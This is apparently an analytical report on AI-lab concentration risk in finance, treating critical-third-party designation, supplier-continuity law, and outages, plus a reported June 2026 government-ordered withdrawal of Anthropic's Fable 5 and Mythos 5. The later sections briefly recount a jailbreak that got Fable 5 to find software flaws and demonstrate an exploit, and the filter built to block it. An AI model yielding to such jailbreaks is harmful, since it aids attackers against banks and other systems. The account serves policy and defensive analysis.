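The UK survey covers 196 of the tens of thousands of firms that the FCA regulates, and the regulators present it as evidence about the participating firms only. Surveys of different samples can give very different results. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares the 75% adoption that the Bank and the FCA found in 2024 with a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Part of the gap comes from including real estate, and part probably comes from firm size, since the plan notes that large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. A sample that leans towards large firms is arguably more useful for assessing financial stability, but it can't show the Treasury how many firms in total use a given supplier.

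Indirect use is a bigger gap. A bank may buy customer-service software from a vendor that sends every query to a lab's API. The bank has no contract with the lab, and it may report the vendor as its supplier or fail to recognise the software as AI. If a hundred banks each bought from a different vendor of this kind, a survey of suppliers would show no concentration, even if all the vendors relied on the same model.

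Firms are aware of this difficulty. In the 2026 survey, 49% said that overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence was a governance problem, and 54% said the same of applying their usual model checks to vendors' models.

Indirect use makes a model's withdrawal harder to manage as well as harder to predict. A lab can warn its own customers before it switches off a model, but it may not know that one of them, a small software company, supplies thirty banks. Those banks might learn of the withdrawal only when the company's product stops working.

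A survey of this sort also cannot show how much harm a loss of access would do. The materiality rating comes closest, but it leaves out how long a firm could manage without the model. A bank might give its top rating both to a model that helps to set its annual lending policy and to one that screens payments every second. It could manage without the lending model for weeks, but losing the payment model might breach its impact tolerance within a day. The harm would also depend on whether staff could take over and whether the bank had already tested another model, which a count of systems does not show.

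To judge whether a lab is critical, regulators would need to know which model version each firm's vital services run on, directly or through a vendor, and how long each service could last without it. Banks should be able to work out most of this, since they already have to identify their vital services and set tolerances for them. Tracing use through vendors would take longer, because each bank would have to ask its suppliers, and some suppliers would have to ask their own.

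### A lab against the designation test

Of the criteria for designation, labs do worst on the importance of the services they support. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The October survey broadly fits that judgement, as it found few agents in payments or trading. The case for designating a lab would have to rest on decision support, where a model does the sorting and a person signs off. That could be enough if several large banks had cut the teams that used to do the sorting, but neither the April judgement nor the survey shows whether they have.

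The number of firms is probably the easiest criterion for a large lab to meet. Most of the respondents use AI, and most of the systems they report are generative. Because there are only a few frontier labs, the biggest very likely serves many UK financial firms, counting those that reach its models through vendors and cloud marketplaces. The type of firm may matter more. Five major banks that relied on one model for fraud handling would make a better case for designation than five hundred small advisers that used it to draft emails.

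Substitutability, meaning how easily firms could replace a lab, is more mixed. Several labs sell models that can do broadly similar work, and a customer can often send the same instructions to a different one. In this respect, a lab looks easier to replace than a cloud company that holds a bank's data and runs hundreds of its programs. But a bank also needs a contract with the second lab. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), firms reported that contract talks with AI suppliers had been slow. A bank that only starts talking to another lab after a withdrawal could easily exceed a 24-hour tolerance before signing a contract. There is also experimental evidence on how well a second model does the work once it is in place.

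A large lab would probably satisfy the Treasury on the number of firms that use it, and might do so on substitutability for firms that have no second contract. But the public evidence doesn't show that its services are important enough. The test also covers threats to confidence in the financial system, which could matter sooner. If the customer-service systems of several high-street banks failed on the same day, people might worry about their money even if every payment went through. This is one of the likelier ways for a lab to become critical, since 34% of full respondents use or plan to use agents for customer communications.

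### Do the cloud designations already cover the labs?

All four cloud companies that the Treasury designated as critical third parties in July 2026 sell access to AI models, including models from other companies. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock therefore has a designated supplier in Amazon, whose duties would extend to Bedrock if the regulators treated it as a systemic service.

This helps a lot with ordinary outages, since hosted models often stop because the computers running them fail. It helps much less when a developer withdraws a model, which a reseller cannot prevent. Amazon could offer a fallback model from another lab, which is an advantage of buying through a marketplace. Each bank would still have to test that model for its own tasks.

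Oversight through the cloud companies would also be uneven. Google develops the Gemini models and sells them through its cloud business, so regulators could probably bring Gemini under oversight by treating it as one of Google Cloud's systemic services. OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to customers as well as through the cloud companies, and this oversight would not cover the direct sales. Two banks could use the same model in the same way but have quite different protection because one bought it from Amazon and the other from Anthropic.

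Reselling also makes the survey evidence harder to interpret. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon might name Amazon, Anthropic or both as its model provider. If many banks name the cloud company, the figures overstate concentration among cloud companies and understate it among AI labs.

A similar problem may arise with the five companies the Treasury added in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, whose products are used across the financial industry. If such a vendor built a lab's model into a core product, the lab could become critical through that single customer, and counting the lab's own contracts with financial firms would not reveal this dependence.

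### The argument over designating labs

The strongest call for designation came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators. In January 2026 it recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the reply from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, quotes the recommendation in full. The committee objected mainly to the delay. The regime was more than a year old, the Treasury had designated nobody, and the MPs could not see why it had been so slow. They also wanted the Financial Policy Committee to formally recommend action if the Treasury continued to delay.

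Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The letter confirms that AI providers are eligible for designation, says that Treasury officials were gathering evidence for designations, and promises that the Financial Policy Committee will monitor the regime. It does not promise the formal recommendation that the MPs had asked for or name any AI provider that might qualify.

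The Bank gave its reasons for patience in the rest of the letter. It said firms' use of advanced AI was not yet systemic, although the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly", and it was collecting evidence and preparing firms in the meantime. The AI Consortium, a group of officials and industry experts that the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025, was studying concentration among model providers and planned to publish its work in 2026. An industry taskforce had agreed on a baseline for how AI suppliers and financial firms should divide responsibility for security. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the sector. One of those scenarios could usefully be the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model. This would show how many banks can cope, and no lab would have to be designated first.

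Parliament published the replies from the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA together on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury shared the committee's view that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the wider economy. The Treasury has since met half of the MPs' demand. The large cloud companies joined the list of critical third parties in July, well before the deadline, but no stand-alone lab had joined by early December 2026. Designation usually takes long enough that a lab could be added by the end of the year only if the process had begun by the summer.

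In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee listed operational risk from AI service providers among its four concerns in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, because a failure at one of them could interrupt vital services. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) goes further. It says that rapid progress in frontier AI significantly increases the risk to financial stability, calls on firms and authorities to reconsider whether key technology providers are resilient enough, and stresses the importance of putting the critical third party regime into operation.

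Supporters of designation could cite this report, but its argument is mainly about attackers. Frontier models find and exploit weaknesses in software, so firms have to patch their systems faster and more often, and hurried changes can cause outages. This is a reason to oversee the companies that supply banks' software and servers. It applies to the labs only indirectly, and it doesn't obviously favour rules that would make a lab slower to switch a model off. If a model were unusually good at breaking into banks, the Bank would presumably want the lab to withdraw it quickly.

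A withdrawal could still weaken the banks' defences in such a case. The July report predicts that frontier AI will help defenders as well as attackers. A bank that had used the withdrawn model to find and fix its weaknesses would have to go back to slower methods, while attackers might have other models.

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has warned that when thousands of firms share the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Another senior FCA official, Sheldon Mills, said in July 2026 that the UK should review whether general-purpose models need regulation of their own because they shape people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). The critical third party regime does not address this concern, since someone who asks a chatbot about pensions is the lab's own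 customer, with no financial firm in between.

UK Finance, which represents banks, comes close to discussing withdrawal in its summary of the July report. It warns that a "precautionary shutdown of a shared service" could disrupt many firms at once, just as an attack on a common provider could. A lab that suspended a model on safety grounds would fit this description. UK Finance considers the regime important but stresses that the Bank also expects other major technology suppliers to be resilient, whether or not the Treasury has designated them. On this view, supervisors can already press banks about any supplier that matters, so leaving the labs undesignated would not mean ignoring them.

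The trade body techUK, which represents technology companies, sees competition as the solution. In a November 2026 paper it argued that "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", and that control and choice among suppliers matter more. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes the paper's interest in greater competition and supplier choice across AI and cloud computing. Many of techUK's members want to sell to banks without answering to financial regulators, so they stand to gain from this argument, but it is still a serious one. If every bank could move to a second lab within its impact tolerance, no single lab would be critical, and a lab could withdraw a dangerous model without much fear of disrupting finance.

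Having several providers to choose from does not automatically protect a bank against losing a model. The bank has to sign a second contract, test a second model and pay to keep both ready, with no visible benefit until something goes wrong. Each bank also has reason to choose the best model available, which may be the one its competitors have chosen. The Treasury Committee's case is stronger here than its complaint about delay suggests, because if banks left to themselves drift towards the same one or two labs, regulators will need some way to deal with those labs before a model becomes unavailable. The case is weak on evidence, since neither the committee's recommendation nor the Bank of England's reply identifies a vital service that would fail if a particular lab withdrew a model.

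## What bank and cloud regulation shows about suppliers that stop

Bank regulators have worried about banks' suppliers since the 1960s, and several laws already stop a supplier from leaving a customer at a bad moment. US regulators can examine a bank's suppliers, a failing bank can hold its suppliers to their contracts, and EU cloud customers can insist on continued service while they move elsewhere. These powers are much better suited to a supplier that has broken down or wants to leave than to a lab that switches off a dangerous model.

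### Examining suppliers in the United States

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, small American banks set up joint companies to clear cheques and do other back-office work more cheaply. Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962 so that regulators could still inspect the work that banks had outsourced. According to Richards in *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, the original law required banks to secure this access by contract, and Congress gave regulators more direct authority over suppliers in 1978. Richards once managed this kind of supervision at the Federal Reserve and became sceptical of it.

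Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, when a bank has another company perform certain services, regulators may regulate and examine that work as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. Unlike in the UK and EU regimes, nobody has to designate the supplier first. The law covers clerical, accounting, statistical and similar work, so a US regulator could probably examine an AI lab today if a bank uses its model to sort fraud alerts.

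That reading isn't certain, because the Act relies on a list of services that Congress drew up long before anyone sold access to a model. Cunningham (2024), in *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, recommends revising the Act's scope and enforcement powers. But in November 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked for evidence about the technology companies that small banks depend on, and counted artificial intelligence among the essential services those companies provide (OCC, 2025).

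The agencies have examined over two hundred technology companies, according to Richards, with a special programme for the 12 to 20 largest. They send their reports only to the banks that use the supplier, and neither the bank nor the supplier may publish them. Regulators feared that suppliers would advertise a federal examination as a seal of approval, and AI labs would probably be tempted to do the same.

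The reports also arrive late. A 2023 audit at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, found that the reports took up to six months to reach banks and were often out of date by then. That is slow for payments software and far too slow for frontier models, which providers soon retire. An examiner could still usefully review procedures that outlast a single model, such as how a lab decides to suspend one and whom it warns.

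The aftermath of Hurricane Sandy in October 2012 is the best test of what these examinations can compel. The storm disrupted a New Jersey processing centre belonging to Jack Henry, a large supplier of banking software, and the banks that used the centre suffered until it recovered. In December 2013, the company signed a formal agreement with regulators to assess, improve and monitor its recovery plans, according to Jack Henry's *Regulatory Agreement* (2013). Orrick's *Prudential Regulators Announce Coordinated Action Against Technology Service Provider* (2014) explains that the company also had to keep a compliance committee that reported to its board in writing every quarter. The agreement ended in March 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2016).

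The regulators could make a supplier prepare better for the next storm, but they took over a year to reach an agreement and more than two further years to end it. They could do much the same with a lab, for instance by requiring it to keep spare capacity on a second model, but they could not have brought a model back that afternoon.

Richards found very few public enforcement cases under the Act and doubts that regulators could use harsher measures, such as fines, against a supplier. When Synapse, a company that connected consumer apps to banks, collapsed in 2024, the FDIC had no power to take over its operations. Richards would like regulators to have emergency powers, including the power to run a failing supplier temporarily. This might have helped Synapse's customers, but a bank regulator would be in a very odd position if it took over a frontier model that the developer had stopped running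 because it considered the model too dangerous.

A different law may give regulators more enforcement power. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that the Federal Deposit Insurance Act reaches independent contractors who knowingly or recklessly take part in certain unlawful actions involving a bank. In September 2026 the agencies went further and announced that they might treat some suppliers of core banking systems as "institution-affiliated parties", which could make them liable for a bank's own violations (Nutter, 2026). This kind of liability hardly threatens a lab that withdraws a model. If anything, it would be a bigger worry for a lab that knew its model was making unlawful decisions for a bank and left it running.

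The same law firm describes the new US approach as closer scrutiny of core suppliers and more flexibility for banks. Alongside the September statement, the agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk that they would not enforce directly. A bank with little bargaining power could accept a supplier's standard terms if it could tolerate the remaining risk. Examiners would not criticise the bank merely because a particular clause was missing, which could include a clause requiring notice before a model is withdrawn. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) stresses that banks would still be responsible for what suppliers do on their behalf. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

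One clause of the 1962 Act comes close to a duty to supply. A bank service company may not unreasonably refuse to serve a bank because that bank competes with its owners, though it can refuse if comparable services are available elsewhere at a competitive cost or if it lacks the capacity. But the U.S. Code's *Bank Service Company Act* defines a bank service company as one that insured banks own, so an independent lab falls outside the clause. The clause also covers only refusals motivated by that competition, so it would not apply to a lab that shuts off a model for everybody.

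### Keeping suppliers in place while a bank fails

When a large bank fails, the authorities try to keep its vital functions going while they restructure, sell or wind down the rest. Much of this process, called resolution, may happen over a weekend. Suppliers have good reason to leave, or at least to demand cash in advance. If the company that runs the bank's data centre or payments software left on Saturday, the bank might be unable to open on Monday, however much new capital it had.

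UK regulators deal with this mainly through the bank's contracts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021) applies to banks and investment firms above certain size thresholds. Under it, a firm identifies its critical services, which are those that have to stay available for its core business or for functions the economy depends on. Its contracts for them should remain valid if it enters stress or resolution, as long as it keeps paying, and the terms and prices should not change as a result. If the authorities sell part of the firm, the buyer should be able to keep using the services for a reasonable period.

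The bank also has to be ready to draw up transitional service agreements, which keep a service going while part of the business moves to a new owner or provider. It cannot write these in advance, since nobody knows how the bank will fail, but it must keep the necessary information up to date, including prices, service levels, dependencies between suppliers and any subcontracting. Such records could help fill one gap in the evidence on AI. If a software vendor passes a bank's fraud alerts to a lab, a good record of the vendor's subcontracting should list the lab.

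These duties fall on the bank. A supplier takes on obligations only by signing the contract, so a bank with little bargaining power may struggle to get the clauses it needs.

Under the UK's Banking Act 2009, a supplier generally cannot treat a bank's resolution alone as a breach of contract that entitles it to leave, provided the bank keeps performing its main obligations. The Bank of England can also suspend termination rights until midnight at the end of the next business day at the latest. If it published its order on a Friday, suppliers might have to wait until the end of Monday. The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 contains similar provisions, and the Single Resolution Board, which plans for the failure of the eurozone's largest banks, asks those banks for similar contract clauses.

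Suppose the bank with the fraud model fails on a Friday. Its model provider could not cancel the contract just because the bank was in resolution, and it could not double its prices. It could probably still withdraw the model version if it discovered over the weekend that the version was unsafe. The contract would remain in force, including any clause allowing early retirement for safety reasons, and the provider would be acting for a reason unrelated to the bank. A stay would probably not prevent this, since ending one version may not count as ending the contract, as with DORA's transition period. The bank would then have to deal with the withdrawal while in resolution.

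Resolution law has features that a continuity rule for labs could copy. It applies only in narrow circumstances, the compulsory part lasts a very short time, and the supplier is paid throughout. It also gives banks and suppliers time to agree the details before anything goes wrong.

The reason for compelling a supplier to keep serving a failing bank applies less easily to AI models. The supplier's main risk is not being paid, which continued payment largely removes, and nobody outside the contract is harmed if a data centre runs for another two days. If a lab had to keep running a model that helped criminals break into computer systems, most of the victims would be outside the contract, and the bank's payments to the lab would not help them.

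### The CrowdStrike and AWS outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and in many cases could not restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already installed it. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, and recovery took days. The UK's FCA used the outage to press firms to finish their resilience work before the March 2025 deadline.

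A model behind an API, by contrast, can be restored without a visit to the customer's machines, so the lab can in principle return service to everybody within minutes of deciding to. The length of the disruption therefore depends on how long the danger lasts, or on how long the lab and the government take to agree that it has passed. A bank cannot predict either with much confidence, because neither is an engineering problem.

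CrowdStrike's update was meant to help computers detect new kinds of attack, and the company sent it to every customer at once because attackers move quickly. Afterwards it introduced staged releases, in which a small group of customers receives a change first. Labs face the same choice when they tighten their filters. Releasing a new filter to every customer at once closes the gap fastest, but if the filter mistakes banks' fraud alerts for fraud, every bank is affected. A staged release would catch the mistake early but leave the weakness open for longer.

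The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 started in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. An automated system that manages internet addresses left a blank entry for one of Amazon's main database services, so other software could no longer find it. Amazon repaired the entry within about three hours, but the knock-on failures lasted roughly 15 hours in all. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble with their accounts. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to ministers to ask why they had not yet designated Amazon as a critical third party.

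Cloud customers can protect themselves against this sort of failure by running a copy of the service in a second region. Many firms had not paid for a copy or had hidden dependencies on Virginia, but the defence works when the fault is local. It does not help when a provider withdraws an unsafe model, because every region runs the same model.

### Leaving a cloud provider

In its 2025 guide on outsourcing to cloud providers, which is not legally binding, the ECB asks the banks it supervises to plan for a worst case in which a cloud service is unavailable and the bank must leave without the provider's cooperation. A bank would face much the same situation if its AI lab withdrew a model. The guidance works best for data and ordinary programs, which a bank can copy and use elsewhere. A bank can't copy a hosted model, so its exit plan has to name a substitute.

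The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" the right to leave mid-contract. According to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*, a customer gives at most two months' notice, and a transition of up to 30 days follows. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend the transition to as much as seven months. An exit could therefore take about nine months from notice.

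According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, the provider must help the customer during the transition, take care to maintain business continuity and keep supplying the service. Pinsent Masons notes that EU policymakers wanted the rules to promote competition and also to improve resilience by making it easier to use several clouds at once. Even customers on free plans have these rights, and small providers are not exempt.

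Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act* treats it as an open question whether the rules cover a model API, because companies often sell AI "as a service". The Act defines a data processing service as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that the provider can scale up and down. An API fits part of this definition well, because it gives many customers on-demand access to a model on shared computers, with capacity that grows as they send more requests.

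The Act probably covers most standard model APIs. One argument against this is that API customers never get hold of any computing resources, because they only send and receive text while the lab decides which machines do the work. That may not matter much, since customers of ordinary online software don't manage servers either, and the Act covers a good deal of such software. DLA Piper (2025) adds that the category of covered services is open-ended and extends beyond the three basic kinds of cloud service. The Act does have exceptions for heavily customised services and for versions that a provider offers only for testing, which might include preview models.

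Even on this broad reading, the Act helps a bank less than the two months and 30 days suggest. The periods protect a bank that has chosen to leave, but they do not give it 90 days' warning when the lab decides to withdraw a model. The Act would conflict with a safety withdrawal if the lab found the model unsafe during the transition, after the bank had given notice. On a strict reading, the lab would have to continue the service under the contract. If the contract allowed safety withdrawals, though, the lab could argue that withdrawing the model complied with it.

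The bank is also limited in what it can take with it. It could export its own instructions, its records of requests and answers, and perhaps the examples it had used to adapt the model, but not the weights, because the Act excludes providers' trade secrets. The exported material would be good for testing a replacement, provided that the bank downloaded the records before it needed them.

### Suppliers that cut customers off on purpose

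The closest cloud precedent for a deliberate withdrawal is Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. Microsoft acted after the EU imposed sanctions on 18 July 2025 on Nayara, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Nayara called the suspension "abrupt and unilateral" and complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Employees lost their email and Teams accounts. Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, as a stopgap (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

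Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the cut-off to the same Monday, but the interruption may have begun several days earlier. It must have lasted between two and twelve days.

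The court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to act. Nayara dropped its petition after Microsoft restored its services, as Thyagarajan explains in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, and the court left it free to return to a tribunal if the problem recurred. Microsoft announced that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The case is therefore weak evidence of any legal duty to supply. It is better evidence of the effect of pressure, since Microsoft reversed its decision within two days, after a lawsuit and some bad publicity.

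Nayara did cut its refinery's output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the case also doesn't show that losing cloud services stops a refinery.

A lab that suspended a model could face a similar lawsuit, perhaps from a more sympathetic plaintiff, such as a bank whose customers could not make payments. Microsoft could safely give way because nothing was wrong with its email service, but the lab would have to choose between defending the suspension in court and restoring a model it believed to be dangerous. The judge might have only days to weigh evidence that the lab would rather keep secret, because publicly explaining how the model could be misused would help people misuse it.

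Sanctions have also cut banks off from a supplier. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect seven Russian banks. The EU gave ten days' notice, which gave the banks' counterparties time to settle payments or find other channels. It could allow ten days because the banks would do limited damage in that time. Governments could give similar notice for some faults in AI models, such as errors in judging loan applications, which staff could correct by hand for a while, but hardly for a model that was helping attackers break into banks.

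Amsterdam Trade Bank, a small Dutch bank with a Russian parent, went bankrupt in April 2022, weeks after US and UK sanctions hit its parent. It reportedly failed because IT companies and other firms stopped serving it, not because it had run out of money. The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme repaid its customers up to the legal limit, which protected depositors without forcing any firm to keep supplying the bank. Few regulators would want to rely on such a scheme for a bank the size of Lloyds. Losing a withdrawn AI model would usually do a bank much less damage, because it would keep its email, its data and its other suppliers.

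### When the service itself is the harm

The duties to keep supplying a customer differ in what starts them and in what allows the supplier to stop.

| Duty to supply | What starts it | What ends it or excuses the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US: service companies owned by banks | A rival of the owners wants the service | A comparable service exists at a competitive cost, or the company lacks capacity |
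| UK: contract clauses for resolution | The bank enters stress or resolution | The bank stops paying, or the contract reaches its end date |
| UK and EU: stay on termination rights | An order from the resolution authority | Midnight at the end of the next business day |
| EU: switching under the Data Act | The customer gives notice | The end of the transition, normally 30 days and at most seven months |

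The excuses concern money, capacity and time, and none covers a supplier that stops because its service is hurting other people. Lawmakers presumably saw no need for one that did. A payroll system or a data centre does harm only when it fails, so a rule that keeps it running for longer harms almost no one. Contracts and other laws may well allow a supplier to stop in an emergency, but a lab would have to rely on those to justify withdrawing a model.

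The CrowdStrike update is the only case here in which continued supply was clearly the problem. Each additional minute put more computers at risk, and the company was right to withdraw the update as fast as it could. Nobody relied on the update, so withdrawing it did not itself harm customers. But a bank may rely on a dangerous model to stop fraud, and a lab that withdrew the model would then protect some people while exposing others to fraud.

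## What happened when models were withdrawn or restricted

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. No government had ended general access to a model before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers had a few hours' warning at best and waited 18 days for Fable 5 to come back. The episode is strong evidence of how quickly customers can lose a model, but weak evidence of how much this would hurt banks, since few of them can have built anything important on models that new. Labs have also rolled back an update, retired a popular model and limited who could use new ones. Those cases did less damage, mostly because customers had alternatives.

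### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software weaknesses. The group's first members, in April, were American technology and financial firms.

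Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). By Friday morning, at least five other companies had contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

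At 1pm Eastern time on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own staff. A breach could bring civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

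The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply just before 9:58pm and an error at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter (Willison, 2026). The error message included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

Willison had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01pm, while Fable 5 was still available, so an attentive customer had at least an hour's notice. In London, the letter arrived at 10:21pm on Friday and the model stopped at 2:59am on Saturday. If the hypothetical bank had been sorting its fraud alerts with Fable 5, most of its staff would have been asleep, and its 24-hour tolerance would have run out before dawn on Sunday. It could have moved to Opus 4.8 only if it had already tested its instructions on that model or was willing to test them over a weekend.

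Better nationality checks would probably not have helped this UK bank. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order's definition of a foreign national covered organisations incorporated outside the United States as well as individuals. Better checks would have helped Americans, who lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign nationals.

### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

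The government's stated reason was national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). An official told Axios that the government was not worried about other companies' models because none had yet surpassed Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a concern that someone in China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how.

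Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government's letter gave no specific evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), at least eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same attack demonstration. The company also argued that if governments recalled every model with this kind of flaw, no lab could release anything new, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

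Outside experts who spoke publicly mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutrally chosen reader. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the same research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models already pose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The order looks excessive on the public evidence, but the government may have had better evidence that it did not share.

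The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post reported by Fortune (2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be roughly true if the administration saw a serious flaw and Anthropic saw nothing that needed fixing.

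Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe but switched it off because it believed the law required it to. Amodei had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

It is uncertain whether the law did so. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military and intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners everywhere. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. Harvard Law Review adds that customers see only a model's answers, not its weights, so it is a stretch to call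 this a release of technology. Members of Congress were questioning the order within a week.

The weak legal basis would not have helped a bank much, because a company that faces criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue later. The department can also act quickly. Kessler testified that this type of letter does not need the formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments that export licences need. Asked what would happen if another lab declined to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal". A bank should therefore plan for another order at similarly short notice, to Anthropic or another lab.

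### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, when he allowed more than 100 listed US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, and Fable 5 stayed off for almost another five days. This was probably because the government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5. Some weeks earlier, according to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had quickly cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos when officials asked it to. A lab that knows its customers individually can remove one without affecting the rest, which is much harder with a model that anyone can sign up for. Banks are well placed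 here because a lab can easily identify them. Checking the nationality of each employee who uses the model would be more work, though the bank could do this itself.

The list was less encouraging for banks outside the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden removal had weakened the cyber defences of US allies. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. A British bank in the programme would have waited longer than an American one for the same model. In the meantime, it could presumably have gone back to the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

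The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, citing the diversion risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, but customers who bought it through resellers (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) had to wait a little longer.

Fable 5 also came back somewhat changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The company acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter limits on coding. The withdrawal had in effect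 become a restriction, and a bank that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

The notification is better than silent rerouting, but it helps a bank only if the bank's software acts on it. A fraud system that ignored the notification would mix answers from two models.

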